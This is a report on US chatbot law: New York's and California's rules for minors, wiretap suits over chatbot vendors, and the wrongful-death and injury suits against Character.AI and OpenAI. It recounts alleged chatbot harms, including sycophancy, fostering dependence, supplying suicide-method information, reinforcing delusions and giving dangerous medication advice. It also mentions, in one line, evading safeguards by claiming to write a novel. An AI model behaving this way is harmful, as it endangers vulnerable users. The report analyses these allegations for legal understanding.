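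Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote New York's law with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that it passed the Assembly unanimously on June 5. Common Sense Media also supported California's risk-based bill, so it evidently did not think that states had to choose between that approach and New York's list of prohibitions.

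### Objections to the two laws

The main criticism of New York's law is that companies cannot tell what it prohibits. Gluck told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law does not define flattery, so a cautious company might remove even encouragement, such as a tutor telling a student "Good work, you've got it".

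A defender of New York's law could reply that a precise list would be easy to evade. If the law banned only the words "I love you", a company could have its chatbot say "You mean everything to me". The attorney general can also write regulations that clarify the terms, but the law takes effect only nine weeks after Hochul signed it, so companies may have to comply before any guidance exists. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is vague too, but a company that makes a sensible effort has a defense under that state's law.

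Age checks in a law meant for children can also require information from adults. In an April 2026 letter on SB 1119, CalChamber's coalition objected that parts of the draft applied to "users" of any age, although the bill was about children's safety. The final text mostly replaces "users" with "child users", but adults still have to go through an age check unless the operator gives everyone the child's version.

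The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* describes the age signal as "privacy protective". This is convincing for apps, since the signal contains only an age bracket and the operator never sees an identity document. It is less convincing for browsers, where the alternatives include face scans and government identification. New York's deletion rule reduces the risk, but adults still have to trust the company, or whoever performs the check, to follow it.

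The American Innovators Network told the Assembly committee that SB 1119 would burden start-ups disproportionately, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties too prescriptive. Legislators later delayed the audits for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. They also let a company use one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

A small company that admits children still needs parental controls, a crisis protocol and a system for reporting incidents. It must also test its safety features with samples of children and parents every two years. The cheapest way to comply may be to exclude everyone under 18, which would have some of the effect Newsom wanted to avoid when he vetoed AB 1064. But a company that cannot afford to test its chatbot's safety for children probably shouldn't offer it to them.

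Other groups thought the California bill was too weak. Children Now and Encode supported it in July but urged legislators to strengthen it, and the Children's Advocacy Institute, Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy made their support conditional on amendments. Several later changes weakened the bill instead. The final law omits the July version's requirements for annual audits, a public report on them by the attorney general and a way for researchers to study the audit data. It also omits the requirement to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of a covered harm.

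Adam Raine's parents nevertheless called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". It passed the Assembly 64 to 4, and its default limits and rules on output are much stricter than anything in SB 243. The critics have a better case on oversight. The weaker audit rules make it more likely that if a company's risk assessment misses a danger, outsiders won't find out until a child is hurt.

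## Why are businesses sued under wiretap laws for having a chatbot?

Website visitors who sue over a chatbot argue that an outside vendor listened in on their conversation with the business and that nobody asked for their consent. For example, a visitor to a clinic's website might type "Do you treat panic attacks?" into a chat window that carries the clinic's name. The software behind the window often belongs to a vendor, which receives the words as the visitor sends them, stores them, and may use them to improve its own products.

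The visitor can sue the vendor for listening, the clinic for helping it listen, or both. All 58 suits in the Baker Botts count are against deployers like the clinic, but a vendor is a defendant in most of the leading cases.

### What the wiretap laws prohibit

Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. A plaintiff must show that somebody intentionally used a device to acquire the contents of a communication while it was in transit. "Contents" means the substance of the message, which includes the question about panic attacks but not the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet).

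The federal law requires only one party's consent. The clinic is a party to the chat, so its contract with the vendor usually provides that consent, even if the visitor knows nothing about it. The main exception is for a party that has the messages intercepted in order to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong that people can sue over). Lawyers dispute whether that wrong must be separate from the interception. In a pending federal appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that it must be (*Stein v. Edward Elmhurst Health*, 2026).

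California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), from 1967, requires the consent of all parties. Chatbot suits rely on two of its sections:

- **Section 631** prohibits tapping a telephone or telegraph line, reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit, using information obtained in these ways, and helping anyone else do any of this.
- **Section 632** prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a "confidential communication".

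Section 632 is hard to use against a chatbot. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) explains that courts generally presume online messages, including chats, are not confidential, because writing leaves a record that the recipient can easily share. A company's promise of privacy can overcome this presumption. A jury found against Meta under Section 632 after Flo, an app that tracks women's reproductive health, passed on information it had promised not to disclose.

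Most chatbot plaintiffs therefore need section 631, which does not require the chat to be confidential. (A Baker Botts footnote blurs this point by placing the words "confidential communication" in section 631.) But a business cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied that rule in June 2025 when it upheld the dismissal of a suit against Papa John's (Proskauer, 2025). The plaintiff had not alleged that Papa John's helped anyone else listen. To win against the clinic, the visitor must show that the vendor was an eavesdropper and that the clinic assisted it.

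### Is the vendor a tool or a third party?

Judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a chatbot vendor is more like the maker of a recording machine or a stranger listening in, since it has something in common with both. Nobody would accuse the manufacturer of eavesdropping if the clinic used a machine to keep its own record of the chat. The visitor would have a better complaint if the clinic let a stranger sit in and take notes for their own business.

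Jenner & Block's *Websites and Wiretap Laws* traces the tests to two federal trial court decisions. Under *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the plaintiff must plausibly allege that the vendor used the messages for its own purposes. Under *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the plaintiff need only allege that the vendor was capable of doing so. The California Supreme Court had not chosen between the two tests when Jenner & Block wrote, and a federal judge still described the law as split in November 2025.

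*Javier* involved a web form, not a chatbot. Florentino Javier filled in the form to get an insurance quote while an outside company's software recorded his actions. He then clicked "View My Quote", which also signified that he accepted a privacy policy. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled that consent must come before the recording, as ArentFox Schiff's *Timing Is Everything* explains. The case then went back to the trial court, which adopted the capability test but found that Javier had sued too late.

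*Yockey v. Salesforce* (2024) applied the idea to chat. Customers thought they were writing to their pharmacies, but Salesforce's software received the messages first. The pharmacies had authorized the service without the customers' consent. According to Pierce Atwood's *AI Tools on Trial*, the claim survived a motion to dismiss because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Salesforce intercepted the chats and could use them for analytics and to improve its products.

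*Ambriz v. Google*, from early 2025, concerned phone calls to companies that used Google's AI call-center software. Google argued that its product was "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article published by the University of Maine's law school, reports that the court sided with the plaintiffs because the software was capable of recording conversations for Google.

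The choice of test often makes no difference, because plaintiffs can allege actual use. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and another company's AI assistant took her name, address and card details. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* explains that the court distinguished between data the vendor used only to serve the customer and data it also used for itself, for instance to improve its system. The allegations covered both uses, so the claim went ahead. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' websites for boasts about training on customer conversations.

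The tests lead to different results for a vendor whose contract with the clinic forbids it to train on chats and that has never done so. Under *Noom*, the suit should end early. Under *Javier*, the visitor could argue that the vendor is still able to train on the chats, even though it isn't allowed to.

The best argument for the capability test is that visitors cannot see inside a vendor's systems. If they had to know about the misuse before suing, many valid claims would fail before discovery. But almost any company that stores messages for another could technically exploit those messages. Read literally, the test could make the firm that hosts the clinic's email an eavesdropper.

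### Why the dental callers lost in Illinois

In January 2026, the court in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* reached the opposite result under a different law, the federal Wiretap Act. Megan Lisota sued Heartland and the phone company RingCentral under that law only. She alleged that when people called dental clinics supported by Heartland, RingCentral used AI to transcribe and summarize the calls and analyze the callers' mood without their knowledge.

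The judge in Illinois agreed that secret listening was a real injury, similar to the old tort of intruding on someone's private affairs. But the federal law exempts interception by a communications provider "in the ordinary course of its business". RingCentral sold an AI-powered phone service, and the judge considered the transcription and analysis essential to it. The judge distinguished this from earlier cases in which companies had used intercepted messages to target advertising. The case was dismissed without prejudice, so Lisota could refile it.

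This is of limited help to chatbot companies because a vendor that only supplies chat software may not count as a communications provider, and the case did not test California's stricter rule on consent. Farley and Saladrigas expect future plaintiffs to favor places where they can add a state wiretap claim. ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026) notes that a judge in California allowed a suit over AI software used during healthcare calls to continue.

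### What the appeals courts have added

Surviving a motion to dismiss is much easier than winning. In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), a customer sued over messages she had sent through the shoe company's website chat, which Salesforce helped to run. Her case went far enough for her to present evidence, including a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for Converse because the evidence showed, at best, that Salesforce could read the messages, and section 631 requires that it read them or tried to.

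The court did not reject the capability test, which concerns whether a vendor counts as a third party. Even if it does, a plaintiff must still prove that the vendor read something. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

An AI chatbot may make that easier to prove, because a language model has to process a visitor's words to answer them, while older chat software could pass a message to a human employee without examining it. A plaintiff could call this processing "reading." The vendor could reply that software does not "read" in the sense legislators meant in 1967, or that the visitor was writing to the chatbot itself, so nobody intercepted anything.

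The Ninth Circuit's other recent rulings have favored both plaintiffs and defendants. In June 2025 it revived a section 631 claim against Bloomingdale's over software that recorded visits to its website (Mayer Brown, 2025). In October it upheld the dismissal of a suit against the maker of a browser extension. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs, who had installed the extension themselves, failed to allege that its maker was an outsider to their communications.

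Federal courts also require standing, meaning a concrete injury, even when a law allows damages without proof of loss. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit found no such injury in *Popa v. Microsoft*, a case about the tracking of a shopper's activity on a website. In 2026 another federal appeals court reached a similar result in a case about a woman who had browsed for pet stairs. Her suit didn't end there, because it went back to state court, where federal standing rules do not apply, according to Inside Class Actions' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*.

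Chatbot plaintiffs have a better argument for standing than those shoppers did, because a question about panic attacks reveals more than a click on a product, and a chat is more like the phone calls in *Lisota*. But a plaintiff who only asked about a shop's opening hours would have a harder time showing an injury.

### What $50 million on paper is worth

CIPA lets a plaintiff claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, and expressly does not require any loss. If a clinic's chatbot handled 10,000 chats with Californians without valid consent, and each chat was one violation, the calculation would be:

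10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million.

The clinic is unlikely to pay that much. The plaintiffs might lose on any of the questions above. If both sides thought there was a 4% chance of a full award, the claim would be worth about $2 million before legal costs. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge to treat 10,000 people as one class, even though some may have seen a different notice or agreed to it. If the judgment bankrupted the clinic, they could collect little of the money.

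The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business coalition, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that in 64 healthcare-related CIPA cases, class members recovered an average of $17.67 each, while lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case. At that rate, the 10,000 visitors would share $176,700, about 0.35% of the theoretical total. The coalition was campaigning to limit such suits, and its figures are not specific to chatbots, but they show that payments can fall far below $5,000.

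In many disputes, a lawyer sends a small business a letter on behalf of one website visitor and offers to settle, and no class action follows. The senator behind California's reform bill described businesses that could not afford litigation but "could afford to settle for a couple thousand dollars". Settling can make sense even when the claim is weak, because a motion to dismiss may cost more, but it also gives the lawyer a reason to send more letters.

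### SB 690 left chatbot suits alone

That bill, Senator Caballero's SB 690, originally exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions. It took its definition from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law for businesses, which lists customer service among those purposes. The exemption would probably have ended most CIPA claims over customer-service chatbots. The state Senate passed the bill 35 to 0 in June 2025.

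The bill then stalled. Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) says labor leaders and advocates for victims of domestic violence worried about losing tools for public enforcement. Privacy groups warned that companies could use household devices to listen to people secretly. In July 2026 the Assembly committee called the exemption "too blunt" because it could protect serious intrusions, and Caballero agreed to replace it.

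The new version covers only claims under CIPA's rule on pen registers. A pen register records which numbers a phone dials, but not what anyone says. Plaintiffs had used the rule against websites that let advertising companies collect visitors' IP addresses. According to the Alliance for Legal Fairness, CIPA suits against California businesses had grown from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. The committee found that pen register claims made up most of the recent surge in website-tracking cases.

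Legislators passed the narrower bill without opposition on August 28, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, only the attorney general can bring pen register claims over websites and apps. The law also applies to pending claims in suits from the previous two years. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) includes the final text, but its outdated summary describes the broad exemption, so a clinic's manager who read only the summary might think the clinic was exempt.

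Chatbot suits are about the words people type, so SB 690 does little to help the defendants and may lead to more of these suits. BakerHostetler's *Examining the Potential Effects of SB 690* reported that plaintiffs were already relying more on section 631 and the federal law in anticipation of the bill. Jones Day notes that these claims are harder to bring, but some get past the first stage. In November, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*, a federal judge in California let a customer pursue a wiretap claim over health information that the company allegedly shared with Google.

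### Are plaintiffs stretching a 1967 law?

Businesses argue that the legislators who wrote these laws were worried about bugged telephones and did not mean to regulate chat windows. Some judges sympathize. In *Gutierrez*, Judge Bybee wrote separately that the telephone clause of section 631 does not cover the internet. He said California had failed to update the clause and added, "It is not our job to do it for them." Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, called CIPA's language "a total mess" and urged legislators to start again.

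Defendants also object to who the plaintiffs are and which businesses they choose to sue. The Alliance for Legal Fairness described a Los Angeles lawyer who targeted about 40 plumbing, heating and air-conditioning companies near Sacramento on behalf of a single plaintiff, also a lawyer. Neither lawyer was a customer of the companies. Such a plaintiff seems to have lost little or no privacy by visiting the companies' websites.

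Privacy advocates answer that the law's purpose matters more than the technology that existed when it passed in 1967. Its preamble warns about "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping on private communications, and California's Supreme Court has told judges to favor privacy when they interpret it. Section 631 also bans reading messages in transit, and courts have long applied that ban to the internet. Judge Bybee objected only to the telephone clause, which most chatbot plaintiffs don't need.

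The two sides disagree about whether other laws already protect visitors. Judge Bybee thought the CCPA probably covered Gutierrez's complaint, and suggested that plaintiffs might prefer CIPA because it pays $5,000 per violation instead of $750. But the part of the CCPA he cited lets people sue when poor security exposes their data, and a clinic deliberately sending chats to its vendor is not obviously a security failure. The Assembly committee says that the CCPA otherwise leaves enforcement to public agencies, so a visitor who couldn't sue under CIPA might have no claim under the CCPA either.

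Applying a wiretap law to chat is easier to justify than applying it to IP addresses. People write to a clinic as they might speak to its receptionist, and they can reasonably object if another company keeps the conversation for its own use without telling them. The penalty is harder to defend, because the same $5,000 can apply whether a vendor exploits someone's medical questions or only stores a question about parking. Legislators could fix much of this by stating what notice a business must give and reserving the large awards for cases where the vendor uses the messages for itself.

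### Why an AI notice is not enough

Companion chatbot laws would not have prevented most of these suits. They generally exempt customer-service bots, which many wiretap defendants run. Even where a law requires a notice, a business that tells visitors only that they are chatting with an AI does not get the prior consent that CIPA requires, because it has not told them that another company will receive the chat or asked whether they agree.

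A single message could disclose the AI and ask for consent to recording: "You are chatting with an AI run by another company, which records this chat and may use it to improve its products. Do you agree?" The message would have to name the vendor and appear before the software starts collecting anything. A privacy policy link at the bottom of the page would be much weaker evidence of consent, especially if the visitor never had to click on it.

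The difference between the remedies under SB 243 and CIPA is hard to justify. If a companion chatbot fails to give a required crisis referral, the user must show an injury to sue under SB 243, and the minimum award is $1,000. A visitor who asks a dentist's chatbot about teeth whitening can seek $5,000 under CIPA without proving any loss. The amounts reflect when and why legislators wrote each law, not how serious each violation is.

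Complying with a chatbot law could create a new wiretap risk. If an operator hires an outside company to scan every chat as part of its crisis protocol, a plaintiff could argue that this company is a third party reading messages in transit. The operator would have a good defense if users had agreed to the scanning beforehand. It would also be safer if it did the scanning itself, because it is already a party to the conversation.

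## How do families sue over suicides and other injuries?

Families who sue over a chatbot mostly rely on product liability and negligence law, as people do after an accident with a faulty car, so they can sue even in states without a chatbot law. By December 1, 2026, a judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None had a known trial date, verdict or appellate ruling, so ChatGPT's part in these deaths and injuries remains an allegation.

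### What the families must prove

Most of the suits over deaths combine four claims. The details vary by state, but in California a family must show roughly the following:

- **Defective design:** The chatbot's design was defective and caused the injury. A jury can find a defect if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The family does not have to show that the company was careless.
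- **Failure to warn:** The company knew, or could have known, of a danger that ordinary users would not recognize. It gave no adequate warning, and this contributed to the injury.
- **Negligence:** The company had a legal duty to take care, did not act as a reasonable company would, and caused the injury as a result.
- **Wrongful death:** A wrongful act, such as one of those above, caused the death. Close relatives can then recover their own losses, such as the dead person's companionship and financial support.

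The lawyers in the first eight California suits against OpenAI object to the same features of ChatGPT. Their memorandum, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user), a push to keep the conversation going, and availability at any hour.

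A jury would have to weigh a feature's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was practical. ChatGPT's memory, for example, lets users resume a coding project where they left off, but the families say it also helped make users dependent. California's Adam's Law turns memory off by default for many minors, and families could cite this as a sign that a safer design was practical.

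Some families also use a shortcut called negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as evidence of carelessness. Four of the first eight suits rely on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. These claims are difficult because the act must be deliberate, and OpenAI can say it never wanted any user to die. SB 243 could be more useful for deaths since January 2026, because a family would only need to show that the operator lacked a required safeguard, such as a crisis protocol, and that this contributed to the death.

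### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI and fallen in love with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He allegedly took some of its replies as encouragement to die. No court decided whether these allegations were true.

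Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and its two founders. She also sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet. All the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. In a motion that *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes, Character Technologies compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output, that Character.AI is a service, not a product, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty toward her son.

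Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on May 21, 2025. As the law firm Winston & Strawn summarizes the ruling, the app is a product when a claim concerns its design, but not when it concerns the ideas or expressions in the app. Garcia could therefore bring a product liability claim over the lack of age checks, for example, but not over a dangerous idea that a character had expressed.

On free speech, the judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". But she also let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center. The two rulings are consistent because she had not decided whether the output was speech. The company could have raised the issue again once both sides had presented evidence.

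In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman calls the judge's doubt that chatbot output is speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech means stringing words together. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. The free speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

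The critics are right that the judge gave little explanation. A defender of the ruling could say that speech normally involves a person who means to communicate something, and that nobody at Character Technologies chose the words Sewell read. But the company chose how to train and present the chatbot, and readers can value a text whoever wrote it. Calling the output speech would not have ended the case, because the First Amendment does not block every lawsuit over speech.

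Garcia's claim about missing warnings survived because she said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. Parents might also miss the warning that SB 243 requires, because it appears where the child uses the chatbot.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and her claims against Alphabet, according to Legal Newsline. Google remained a defendant. Garcia had alleged that Character.AI's model originated at Google, and that Google helped build it into the app and supplied cloud services. The judge found these allegations enough to treat Google, for now, as the possible maker of a defective component.

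Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could become liable for what they build. Hawaii's new law protects model developers from this kind of liability, but only for violations of that law. A family there could still try the argument from *Garcia* in an ordinary injury suit.

Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026. The terms do not appear to be public. FIRE explains that federal defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. No appeals court is known to have reviewed the ruling, which other judges can follow or ignore.

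### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair business practices.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents allege that ChatGPT gradually became Adam's "confidant and therapist". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that they also accuse it of giving him information about suicide methods. They say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material. If they can prove this, it would help both their design and negligence claims, since it suggests a safer design existed and OpenAI chose not to use it.

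OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company said that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, Adam also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. According to PC Gamer's account of the same filing, he said they had ignored him.

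OpenAI accused the parents in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) of quoting "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, out of public view. The parents then chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Each side has a reason to pick the messages that help it, so both sides' summaries warrant caution.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases in one proceeding, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The Raines may have objected partly because of the delay, since theirs was the oldest case and the order paused all of them until a new judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. As of early December, *Raine* had no known trial date, and no court is known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

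### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The proceeding's official name is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, California's way of giving one judge similar cases from different counties. Each family keeps its own claim and could get its own trial. The cases are not a class action and have not merged into one, although National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) calls this consolidation in its headline.

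Coordinating the cases mainly saves work. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the first eight cases would need testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Without coordination, an OpenAI engineer might have to answer the same questions eight times, and judges in different counties could disagree on whether ChatGPT is a product.

The proceeding began with 12 cases and had grown to 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June. The total against OpenAI is higher than 33 because that count leaves out suits in federal court. Wiretap suits outnumbered injury suits in the spring, but the gap has probably narrowed since then.

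*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four suits from October 14, 2026 over alleged harm from OpenAI's products. The plaintiffs are James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib. The nonprofit Tech Justice Law filed all four suits with other lawyers and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding.

**Habib** concerns Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor and led him into dark conversations about life and death. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. When Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation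 or alert emergency services. SB 243 requires neither step, but a jury in a negligence case could still decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

The plaintiffs in **Hill** and **Works** survived. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused both to develop psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Their lawyers say both are now recovering.

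The newer cases may be harder to handle together. The first eight cases all involved GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and harm in or after April 2025. Mathias Habib's conversations took place about a year later, when OpenAI had newer models and had added parental controls. His family may need separate evidence about the version he used, and OpenAI can argue that it had improved its safeguards by then.

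### Delusions, violence and medical advice

Three of the first eight plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are also survivors. They say ChatGPT caused "AI-related delusional disorder", their lawyers' term and not an established diagnosis. They can testify about what they believed and why, but OpenAI can also question them about other possible causes, such as earlier illness, drugs or lack of sleep.

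Some suits are about people who may never have used ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) describes the case of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old in Connecticut. Police say her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had cited the similar suit in state court. The ruling addressed whether two courts could handle related cases at once, not whether ChatGPT played any part in the deaths.

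Lawsuits over two mass shootings concern what OpenAI knew about the shooters. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the authorities although it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning".

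If that is true, OpenAI can hardly say it knew nothing about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But the families must also show that the company had a duty to act. American courts generally don't require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. California made an exception for therapists in 1976, when its Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and it counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. A broad duty to report threats could lead to police visits over fiction and dark jokes. A duty limited to accounts that the company's reviewers already consider dangerous would be easier to defend.

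Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice:

- A Florida pastor says that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs), as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a license.
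- The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, say it acted as a "drug coach" and failed to warn him about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026).

Causation may be easier to prove here than in a suicide case. If the chat log contains a medication schedule and the patient followed it, doctors can testify about whether the schedule was dangerous. OpenAI's better defense may be that adults know a chatbot is not a doctor, especially if the app told them so. The strength of that defense depends on how confident the advice sounded and where the warning appeared.

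### Causation when the user was already ill

OpenAI's main defense in *Raine* is that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. Many other plaintiffs face the same problem. For example, a California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

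A family can win such a case even if the person was already ill. In California, the family must usually show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only factor. Similarly, a careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if a healthier man would have been unhurt, but not for bones that were already broken. Adam's parents cannot win if he would have died at the same time without ChatGPT.

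Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so that the defendant is not its legal cause. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide, or had a duty to prevent a suicide it could foresee. The families have good evidence that OpenAI could foresee suicidal users in general, because it trained ChatGPT to refer them to help.

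The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT repeatedly did what a responsible friend would do, while the parents can argue that it detected the danger 100 times and still continued the conversation. The number means little without a count of Adam's messages and a record of what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

Chat logs give these families evidence that relatives rarely have after a suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the approving farewell that ChatGPT allegedly sent in response to the last messages of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. A jury may find such a message hard to forgive. But a log cannot show what the person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently, so both sides will need expert witnesses. Mathias Habib's family has an advantage on this point if, as its lawyers say, he had no history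 of mental illness. OpenAI could still argue that his family didn't know about his problems.

### Misuse and the terms of service

OpenAI also argues that it should not be responsible for the result because Adam broke its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Companies do have a defense when somebody uses a product in a way the maker could not have expected. For example, a ladder maker is not liable to a customer who uses the ladder as a bridge between two roofs.

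This argument is weak when the user was suicidal. OpenAI's safeguards show that it expected such users, and a person in a crisis is unlikely to stop because of a usage policy. Minors can usually get out of contracts, and Suzanne Adams never agreed to any terms for her son's chats. The policy would matter more if a user had worked hard to get around the safeguards, for instance by repeatedly claiming to be writing a novel. Even then, the families could say that OpenAI should have expected such an obvious trick.

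A user's misuse can also reduce an award without defeating the claim, because California juries divide fault by percentage. If a jury valued a family's loss at $5 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the user, the company would owe at most $3 million. Jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a 16-year-old in a mental health crisis.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most suits over information that somebody else provided. For example, it generally protects Facebook from a suit over a stranger's post that encourages a teenager to self-harm. If ChatGPT produces the same message, no other user wrote it, and Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over content that the company helped create, even in part.

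A chatbot's reply to a particular teenager is new text, not somebody else's post. A company could still argue that it only rearranges other people's information, because its model learned from other people's writing and responds to whatever the user types, but this is not very convincing. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument because its users write descriptions of many of the characters, though the model still produces the replies.

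Goldman's detailed analysis of *Garcia* covers speech, products, duty and warnings, but no decision on Section 230. The case therefore does not support Stan's statement that courts have already rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. Companies may also be reluctant to use that defense, because they would have to argue that the words came from somebody else, which would weaken a claim to their own free speech. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

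### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. Goldman sides with OpenAI, arguing that product liability is for physical goods and that nobody can separate an app's design from its content, because a "defect" only matters through what the app tells people. He also sees design choices as expression, and notes that an Illinois court relied partly on the First Amendment when it rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive.

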